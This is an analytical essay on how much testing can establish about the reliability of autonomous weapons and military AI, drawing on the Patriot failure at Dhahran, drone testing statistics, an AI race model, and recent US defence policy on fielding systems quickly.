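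The United States has accepted that it cannot recall its nuclear missiles or destroy them by remote command after launch. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed equipping them to self-destruct on a coded command in case of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Critics objected that an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy deliberately launched missiles in flight.

Over short distances, crews can control a drone by cable instead of radio. Since 2024, Russian and Ukrainian crews have flown large numbers of drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The crew can call off the attack until the last moment, and an enemy cannot jam the connection or hijack it by radio. But the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can fly.

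## What testing can show about reliability

An armed force can test a weapon for bad design, poor recognition, harmful interactions and weak security before using it. One failed test may reveal a fault nobody suspected, but a run of successful tests is only limited evidence of how rarely the weapon will fail in war.

### Counting trials

Suppose a drone has probability *p* of failing each time it identifies an object, and each trial is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5 per cent at

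*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Testers who see no failures in about 3,000 trials of a drone can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing those trials without a failure. The probability that the drone meets this standard need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how reliable the drone was likely to be before testing.

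| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| Below 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Good systems can also fail such a test. A drone that fails once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tenth of the rate the standard allows, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

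After a failure, engineers repair the fault and test again, but repeating the same test until the drone passes is too lenient. A drone that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 2,995-trial test. Even if the repairs don't make it more reliable, it will probably pass at least once in 14 tests.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) sets out a stricter rule, using the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software must handle about 4,600 simulated emergencies without failing. If it fails on the 1,000th, it must handle another 5,635 after the repair, because an early failure suggests that it has other faults. If it fails on the last one, it must handle another 2,033. The rule assumes that the repair doesn't introduce a serious new fault.

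### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

These figures hold only if the trials resemble the situations the weapon will meet in use. The reactor's owner had a simulator that could produce realistic emergencies in realistic proportions, but armies seldom know in advance what a weapon will have to do in a war.

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the battery's computer, which had been running for more than 100 hours.

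The computer counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer's 24-bit registers stored a slightly smaller value. The converted time therefore fell behind by about 0.0000000954 seconds with each tenth counted. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error grew to about 0.34 seconds. The radar used the converted time to choose the small area of sky, called the range gate, in which to look for the missile next.

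| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, and the system could no longer track a Scud. GAO's distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too large for the system to track a Scud.

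The designers built Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place and kept running. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli case unusual and did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how many hours that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

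A single test on a computer that had run for two days would have exposed the clock fault. More trials of the usual kind would not have helped, because even in 3,000 interceptions, each within an hour of switching the computer on, the clock error would never have exceeded 0.0034 seconds. The army ran an endurance test after the war.

Test results also apply only to the software version tested. The army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so earlier successes are weak evidence about the repaired version until it too has run for a long time.

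### Why learning systems are harder to test

The clock error was simple enough for an engineer to calculate from the code. Engineers can't work out when a trained network will fail by reading its code, so testers depend more on trials, each of which covers only a small part of the conditions in which the network may operate.

*CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the reliability of learned components, uses a separate failure rate for each type of situation because a single overall rate can mislead. Suppose a drone completes 3,000 trials without failure, but only 100 of them are in snow. Only those 100 count for a winter campaign, and they support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100. Five kinds of weather, four of terrain, three times of day and five types of target make 300 combinations. Spread evenly, the 3,000 trials give ten for each combination, which can't rule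 out a failure rate of 25 per cent in any one of them. Testers would need nearly 900,000 failure-free trials to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 for each combination separately.

Trials may also be less independent than they look, a problem that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines. If the 3,000 images come from 30 flights, images from the same flight share the same light, camera and ground. In the extreme case, where the network gets either every image from a flight right or every one wrong, testers have the equivalent of 30 trials and can claim only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

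Retraining can cause errors in conditions where the old version of a system did well, so earlier test results don't establish how reliable the new version is. The Department of Defense wants developers to show that they can quickly reprogram an autonomous weapon that does something unintended, and it requires new tests after changes. A force that retrained its drones every week would need about 3,000 new trials a week to support the 1-in-1,000 claim for each version. Reusing the old test images is cheaper, but if engineers keep adjusting the network until it passes, passing is no longer good evidence of how it will perform on new images.

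A swarm's behaviour can change with its size even if its software stays the same. Suppose every drone sends one message a second to every other drone, over a channel that can carry 5,000 messages a second. Ten drones send 90 messages a second and 71 send 4,970, but 72 send 5,112, so some messages arrive late or not at all. Tests with ten drones would not reveal this problem. Rare conflicts between drones also become more likely as the swarm grows. If any two drones have a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting in each other's way on a sortie, a swarm of ten has a 0.4 per cent chance of at least one conflict and a swarm of 100 has a 39 per cent chance.

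Random trials will probably miss a flaw that shows up once in 10,000 cases, but an enemy who finds it can exploit it at will. Testers can search for such flaws by acting as the enemy, which is called red-teaming. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) recommends that the Pentagon invest in it. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but finding none does not measure the failure rate, because the result depends on the team's skill and time.

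### A fault found in flight testing

The YFQ-42A is a jet-powered drone that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, in which uncrewed aircraft will fly alongside crewed fighters. It first flew in August 2025. On 6 April 2026 one crashed after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

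The YFQ-42A was a total loss, and General Atomics paused flights for six weeks. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and flights resumed after a joint review with the Air Force. Its president, David Alexander, said the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot developed for this drone (Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

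The autopilot handles the basics of flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that it is separate from the "AI pilot", the mission software that chooses manoeuvres on a human operator's directions. The crash is therefore not evidence that the AI pilot failed, but it does show that a fault in a much more ordinary calculation can bring down a drone with advanced mission software.

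Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme for the Air Force, said the response "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", in a statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. Helfrich has a point, since the same error in combat could have destroyed several aircraft at once. But the official explanation comes from the drone's maker and its customer, who have not said publicly why earlier checks missed the error. Finding one fault in testing also doesn't show how many remain. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the corrected drone crashes on fewer than one flight in 100, the testers would need 299 flights without a crash.

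Testing has since moved on to weapons. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the drone fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Releasing a missile changes an aircraft's weight and balance, so the test presumably put new demands on the kind of calculation that failed in April.

The drone's software will keep changing. In June the Air Force awarded separate contracts for the programme's aircraft and for its mission software, which it wants to be "easily updatable". Each update could improve the drone's tactics or correct a fault, but the earlier flights would not have tested the updated version.

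### Simulation, staged release, monitoring and proof

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials and to try situations too dangerous to stage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that enough testing of a complete system may be feasible where engineers can automate it or trust a realistic simulator. Engineers need separate evidence to justify trusting the simulator. A simulator that agrees with reality on 100 flights out of 100 may still be wrong about 3 per cent of flights. Ten million simulated interceptions would not have exposed Patriot's fault if the simulator had reset the clock before each one. GAO found in July 2026 that few major American weapon programmes test a complete digital prototype in a digital version of its operating environment.

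Staged release puts a few units into service first, preferably where a mistake would do little harm. This tests the system in real conditions with real crews while limiting the damage. But a small first stage will probably miss rare faults. If a drone fails once in 1,000 sorties, 200 sorties have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing the fault. The next stage may also differ from the first in a way that affects reliability, as the Gulf differed from Europe for the Patriot missile system. A country under attack may have to deploy all its units at once instead.

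Monitoring extends testing after a weapon enters service. The Department of Defense requires a system for detecting changes in a weapon's surroundings, data and use that could contribute to failures. Monitoring can catch faults that testers did not anticipate, but only once the weapon is in use, and the first sign may be a wrongful strike. It also depends on keeping records and on someone acting on them. Patriot had no built-in recorder in 1991, and American commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. The Israelis did attach them, and the US Army learned of the fault from their data.

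Formal proof can cover every case at once. Engineers describe a program mathematically, state a property such as "the launcher stays locked outside this area", and prove that the program can never violate it. In a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers put seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, on an uncrewed helicopter. Attackers who already controlled one part of its computer could not reach the flight controls from there.

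Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. The lock would still open in the wrong place if someone had spoofed the drone's position. If a proof about Patriot had assumed exact arithmetic, it could have been flawless and the battery would still have missed the Scud. Proving that recognition works is even harder, because nobody can write down mathematically what every tank looks like. Engineers can prove narrower properties of a network, for example that no change in brightness below a set size will alter its label for a given image. They can also put a simple, proven lock around a network even if they can't prove anything useful about the network itself.

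### How much evidence a use requires

Full assurance is impossible for any weapon, and defenders of less demanding tests argue that the question is therefore how much evidence a given use requires. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can't support the safety levels that aviation demands of critical software. Airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence through failure-free operation alone would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years on one aircraft. Airlines fly anyway, relying on proven designs, backups and long experience as well as tests.

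The amount of testing needed can then depend on the harm a failure could cause. Suppose a commander plans 100 strikes and will accept, on average, no more than one civilian death across all of them. If a wrong strike would kill one person on average, a failure rate of 1 in 100 is acceptable, and 299 clean trials can support it. Near a crowded market, where a wrong strike might kill ten, the rate must be 1 in 1,000. Supporting that rate takes 2,995 clean trials, so a drone with only 299 could be fit for the first use but not the second.

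The number of trials needed also depends on the weapon being replaced. If that weapon hits the wrong target once in 50 strikes, 149 trials without a wrong strike, under the same conditions, are enough to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the new one is better. Waiting for 2,995 would mean more wrong strikes by the old weapon.

Evidence from outside the test can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose engineers believe that a drone fails either once in 10,000 attempts or once in 100, and think the lower rate is 90 per cent likely because similar drones have done well. After 300 trials without a failure, that probability rises to 99.4 per cent. If they had started at 50 per cent, the same trials would raise it only to 95 per cent. Engineers can justify running fewer trials if the earlier drones really are similar, but they could also arrive at the 90 per cent figure through optimism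 about a new design. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* describes one safeguard, in which assessors state only the limited prior beliefs they can justify and then calculate with the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them.

Perfect assurance may be unattainable, but that does not excuse relying on evidence about the wrong conditions. At Dhahran, the army needed only to check how long its Patriot missile batteries were running. Engineers in other industries write an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. *Safe AI* (2022) warns that attempts to turn such a case into a single confidence figure can give implausible results, and describes an alternative that builds confidence by removing sources of doubt one at a time. If a list of Patriot's assumptions had included "the battery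 will run for less than eight hours", any crew in the Gulf could have reported that it was false.

The Department of Defense accepts the principle behind the objection. Its policy bases the standard of testing on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement and calls for "sufficient confidence", not certainty. The department also tells officials to develop minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the policy gives no figures. Unless someone sets the figures for a particular weapon and use before the trials begin, officials in a hurry to field the weapon can call any result sufficient.

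## Pressure to field systems quickly

Officials often rush weapons into service because they expect a rival to field a better one first. A country that skips a year of testing gets the whole advantage of being early, but its allies, civilians and opponents suffer part of the harm if the weapon goes wrong. Its rival faces the same choice, so both may end up with weapons that are less safe than either wanted.

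### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this claim mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but they suggested that it also applies to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, each of *n* competing teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, from 0 if it doesn't mind which team succeeds to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad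 as a disaster.

The next step is to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, so all the teams choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

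*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race is as likely to end in disaster as in success.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
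|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams. It is also safer when *µ* is larger, because a team gains little by cutting precautions when skill decides the outcome. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks with safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

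The assumptions fit a single decisive invention better than weapons. Armed forces field many systems over many years and can learn from each other's accidents. A faulty drone is also more likely to hurt the side that launched it than to ruin everyone. If each team valued a rival's failure as highly as its own success, then in the simplest case in the table, with two teams, full enmity and no knowledge, each would choose a safety level of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would halve to 25 per cent. By this reasoning, self-interest should discourage a force from fielding weapons that endanger its own troops more than it discourages fielding weapons that endanger foreign civilians.

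Nobody has measured *e* or *µ* for a real weapon, so the model can be used to identify what raises or lowers the risk, but not to estimate its size. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines how much the danger in a race between states depends on which state is ahead and on how sharply safety trades off against performance.

### Haste without an arms race

Paul Scharre thinks competition to adopt AI may lower safety standards, but he argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Center for a New American Security, 2021) that it does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. He describes AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition" that the organisation best able to use the technology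 will win.

Scharre argued in an earlier article, summarised in CNAS (2019), that a country should worry less about falling behind than about everyone rushing to deploy unsafe systems because they believe they are in a race. The model illustrates how much such a belief could matter. When all capabilities are known, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it wrongly believes that it is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 80 per cent.

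On this view, politicians who talk of a race may help create one. Lawfare gives several American examples, including Senator Ted Cruz's advice to beat China by outracing it "in innovation" instead of burdening developers with rules. However, speeches are weak evidence of what engineers and testers do, and the orders they receive are better evidence.

### American policy since 2025

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
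|---|---|---|
| Cut to the Pentagon's operational test office | May 2025 | In effect |
| AI strategy memo | 9 January 2026 | In force |
| Presidential order to update Directive 3000.09 | June 2026 | Deadline passed on 3 September with no new text made public |
| Instruction on software development | 8 September 2026 | In force |
| Counter-drone memo | 28 September 2026 | In force, as corrected on 5 November |
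| Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced 30 September 2026 | Planned, with a first capability due by 1 October 2027 |

The Department of War's (2026) strategy memo also contained the demand for "any lawful use" that led to the dispute with Anthropic. In it, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means that an AI system pursues what its users intend. He made the comparison about military AI in general. It may well be right for a tool that summarises supply records, where a wrong answer wastes an hour, but it is much harder to defend for an agent that assigns drones to targets.

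Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Officials must report monthly on how fast the main projects are deploying. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also told officials to "eliminate blockers to" testing and certification, among other things, which could mean making tests quicker or doing without them.

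The board could arguably waive the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, because the Directive is department policy, not statute. Hegseth did not mention the Directive, however. The unclassified memo calls for measures of speed, use and "mission impact", but not of accidents or errors.

President Trump's June order told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and, in the same section, to put AI through "rigorous" testing. It also called for a test range for national-security AI and a yearly review of the Directive. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods. These go to White House officials before any publication, so outsiders can't tell whether the two met the deadline. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the order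 makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for AI. Much therefore depends on the Pentagon's own testers.

The most independent of those testers work for DOT&E, the operational test office, which Congress created in 1983. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46. He said some of its work was redundant and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The effect is hard to see so far. The office assessed the survivability of 12 systems in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with an average of about 15 a year over the previous nine, but the difference could easily be chance, and the cut came eight months into the year.

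AI oversight is also short of staff. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that a GAO audit found the office in charge 70 per cent understaffed, nearly half of its responsible AI plan unfinished, and its main coordinating council inactive for months.

### Faster approvals and new safeguards

The counter-drone rules change the incentives of officials who approve equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that reviewers must treat delay as an operational risk. Permission to connect tested systems to military networks should take days or weeks instead of months. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) adds that an official who refuses a request must give written reasons to the task force leading the counter-drone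 effort. If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

Some of these changes need not reduce safety. The armed services may no longer repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A second team might find nothing new in the same test data. It is harder to recognise a material change. The Patriot battery at Dhahran had the same computer as in its tests, but the important change was how long the crew left it running.

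The rules also allow interim approvals where tests indicate "low or manageable risk". How much that lowers the standard depends on how many tests officials consider enough, and the published summary gives no figure.

In November Hegseth reissued the memo with small changes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must now record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The new version drops a sentence about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel's help. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser. Because the task force's job is to speed up fielding, this could weaken the review, but it may only reflect a reorganisation. The Pentagon has not explained the change.

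The software instruction mostly adds safeguards. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction encourages the use of AI to write code but requires a person to review and approve any AI-written change to functions that affect safety or security. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, put it through the same checks as other code, and record which models produced it. These records would help an investigator trace a fault. But if AI triples the amount of code and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers can give each line only a third as much attention.

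Hegseth wants to bring these efforts together in one organisation. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that he had already created a single manager for unmanned systems. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Autonomous Warfare Command would go further by both buying and using drones, with operators and engineers working together to adapt quickly and repeatedly. The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners intend to consult Congress by the end of December and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. If Congress passes no law, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. Operators who also control the money can get faults fixed quickly, but they may also find it easier to approve a weapon they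 badly want.

### Congress's response

Senators from both parties have sought limits. The Senate's defence bill would write some of the Directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Barrier Removal Board could then not waive those rules, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks but does not define them. In June the bill had not reached the Senate floor.

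In the same month, the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego warned that compressing test schedules could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths in allied countries. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The Directive permits fully autonomous weapons, so it requires less than that. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, is less worried about a rewrite of the Directive. He trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, which fits the version of the race model in which accidents mainly hurt the system's owner. He would still like Congress to require human judgement by law.

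### Looking for failures caused by haste

Good evidence of haste would be a check that someone skipped, shortened or overruled and that would probably have caught the fault. A failed test isn't enough by itself, since tests exist to find failures. The Minab school strike comes closest to such evidence, because commanders bypassed warnings about old data in a rush to supply targets. But the error was in a database rather than in a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too soon.

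In the summer of 2025 a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix its software, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which broke the story that August, named the builders as the American companies Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters' sources blamed software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats and autonomy software from other suppliers. The Pentagon paused a contract with one of these suppliers, L3Harris. L3Harris would not discuss the accident but said it stood behind its product's safety.

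The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. A hurried programme would be expected to find basic faults after large-scale production has started, but slow American programmes have often done so too. Reuters did not report that the Navy had skipped a check.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 on several problems with Anduril's products. In a Navy exercise that May, more than a dozen drone boats running its Lattice software rejected commands and stopped in the water. Sailors warned that people could die if nobody fixed the faults. Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets. Anduril replied that such setbacks are normal in weapons development, that its engineers were making progress and that its technology had no fundamental flaws.

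The company's reply is reasonable for the boats. They had a rule that made them stop when something went wrong, and the exercise exposed a fault before an enemy could. The reply is less convincing for the Altius, because Ukrainian crews were using the drone in combat rather than testing it.

Forbes reported in 2025 that a V-BAT drone made by Shield AI, another American drone maker, had partly severed a serviceman's fingers during a demonstration the year before. A propeller injury is poor evidence about the drone's AI, though it may reveal something about training or handling procedures.

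The most detailed document is an internal US Army memo of September 2025 about a prototype of its new command network, which Anduril was building with Palantir, Microsoft and other firms. The Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, rated the prototype "very high risk". According to the memo, the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment.

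Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Palantir denied that anyone had found flaws in its platform, and Army officials said they had since dealt with the problems. If so, the review worked as it should, because an official who could withhold approval examined an early version and the developers corrected it. But Hegseth now wants to speed up approvals, including reviews of this kind. A reviewer with only a few days might have found the missing access controls, which are obvious, but missed the flaws buried in the code.

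No public investigation has traced an accident with an AI-enabled weapon to a test waived to save time. This is only slightly reassuring, because most of the American measures are less than a year old and armed forces seldom publish such findings.

### Accidents from slow development

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that slow, rigid development also causes accidents. The Pentagon has traditionally bought software by the "waterfall" method. Officials write the requirements, and contractors then design, build and test the program in strict order. Users mostly see it at the end, when the important choices are hard to undo. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affected safety came during concept development.

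Late user feedback causes several problems. Users get confusing displays and controls. John Hawley, the army psychologist, recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Developers also fail to learn how crews will use a system, as with the long running times at Dhahran. When users do report a hazard, it can be too expensive to fix.

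In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The crew were confused about which station controlled the steering and engines. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but its own review criticised designers who add automation without considering its effect on operators who learned on older equipment. The Navy later decided to replace touchscreen throttles with physical ones. Ding contrasts this with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where planners used software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that continually updates its programs in response to users.

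Ding selected three accidents and one success, which show how slow feedback can lead to an accident but not how often it does. He also accepts that users can't foresee every situation. His argument still undermines the race model's assumption that every precaution slows development, because showing a prototype to the crew in the first month can make a weapon both safer and quicker to finish.

Speed can mean the time before a weapon enters service or the time between a crew's complaint and a working correction. Patriot was slow in both respects. Hegseth's January memo calls for quick deployment and for feedback from operators "within days not years". Ding's evidence supports quick feedback, but it gives no reason to think that early deployment without feedback would be safe.

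### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine has made the largest-scale attempt to correct systems quickly. Many of its drone makers talk to front-line crews every day and change radios and software within weeks, because Russian jamming makes a fixed design useless. The American company Skydio sent drones to Ukraine that coped badly with jamming. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that they had not been a success at the front. Skydio developed its next model with advice from Ukrainian users.

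Whether fielding a system early and updating it in service makes it more reliable depends on how much each update reduces failures. Suppose one drone enters service early and fails on 4 of every 100 sorties, but each monthly update cuts its failure rate by 15 per cent. A better-tested drone fails on 2 of every 100 and gets no updates during its first year. If each flies 100 sorties a month, the early drone becomes more reliable after its fifth update and fails about 23 times over the year, compared with 24 for the better-tested drone. If each update cuts the failure rate by only 5 per cent, the early drone fails about 37 times.

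Even with good updates, the early drone fails about 13 times in its first four months, compared with 8 for the other. The difference hardly matters if a failure means that a cheap drone falls in a field, but it matters a great deal if a failure means an attack on the wrong vehicle. Ukraine publishes no accident rates, so the claim that its drones have become more reliable rests mainly on accounts from makers and crews, who are well placed to know but also have reasons to speak well of the drones.

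Russia has fielded at least one robot before it was ready. It sent the Uran-9, a small remotely controlled tank, to Syria in 2018. A Russian military researcher reported at a conference that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The army still announced in early 2019 that it was adopting the vehicle. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a prototype of Russia's S-70, a large combat drone, over Ukrainian-held territory, apparently because its operators had lost control of it. Moscow has not explained the incident. Using prototypes in a war zone suggests impatience, but both systems failed because of their control links, and AI is not known to have chosen targets in either case.

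Most of the evidence about China comes from what its experts write. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles in 2024 and found that many expressed concern about unreliable AI, poor data and inadequate testing. This counts against the idea that China will field any system that has worked once. However, the articles do not show what China's armed forces do when a commander wants a weapon quickly, and China does not publish accident reports. An American official who cannot see Chinese test standards may assume they are low and feel pressure to match them.

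### The cost of delay

People can also die while forces wait for a better-tested weapon. In January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. Deaths like these are why Hegseth wants late approval of a counter-drone system to be treated as a risk in itself.

The best-known American case of delay in fielding equipment involves armoured trucks. In February 2005 Marines in Iraq urgently requested almost 1,200 vehicles designed to survive roadside bombs, but the request stalled and large-scale buying began only in 2007. In 2012 the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared casualties in units with different vehicles and found that the new trucks had saved no more lives than much cheaper ones with medium armour. This casts doubt on the common view that bureaucracy caused hundreds of deaths. Delay probably did cause deaths where troops kept using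 lightly protected vehicles, but giving those troops medium-armoured vehicles could also have saved lives.

Suppose a new defensive system would save two lives a month, and testers want another six months. Waiting would lead to 12 deaths that the system could have prevented. But the system may have a fault that the tests would find and that would otherwise kill 60 people. If the chance of such a fault is 10 per cent, fielding the system now would cause 6 deaths on average, so waiting is the worse choice. At 30 per cent, fielding it now would cause 18 deaths on average, so waiting is better. The two choices are equal at 20 per cent. Nobody knows the probability exactly, and an official under pressure to approve the system can easily persuade himself that it is below 20 per cent.

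The sum also counts all deaths equally. Delay mostly kills the force's own soldiers, whose deaths their commanders can count. A fault may kill refugees, whose deaths may go uncounted because nobody returns to the site. An interim approval that keeps a system away from civilians, or only lets it recommend shots, might provide most of the benefit of early fielding with much less risk.

To find out whether hurried systems fail more often than others, the Pentagon would have to record every sortie and every failure or near miss, along with the software version, the tests that officials waived and the time until a correction reached the crew. Analysts would need about 2,300 sorties in each group to distinguish a failure rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent with reasonable confidence. They would also have to compare systems of similar complexity, because officials probably approve the simplest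 systems fastest. Existing accident categories depend largely on injuries and the cost of the damage, so the loss of a cheap drone may barely count.

A full comparison would also need to include how many people died while a system waited for approval, and whether the system would have saved them. Hegseth's counter-drone rules will produce some of this data, because officials must now report each delay and denial. Published accounts of the rules mention no equivalent record of quick approvals that ended in an accident. Unless Congress or the Pentagon requires one, the data will show the harm caused by caution but not by haste.

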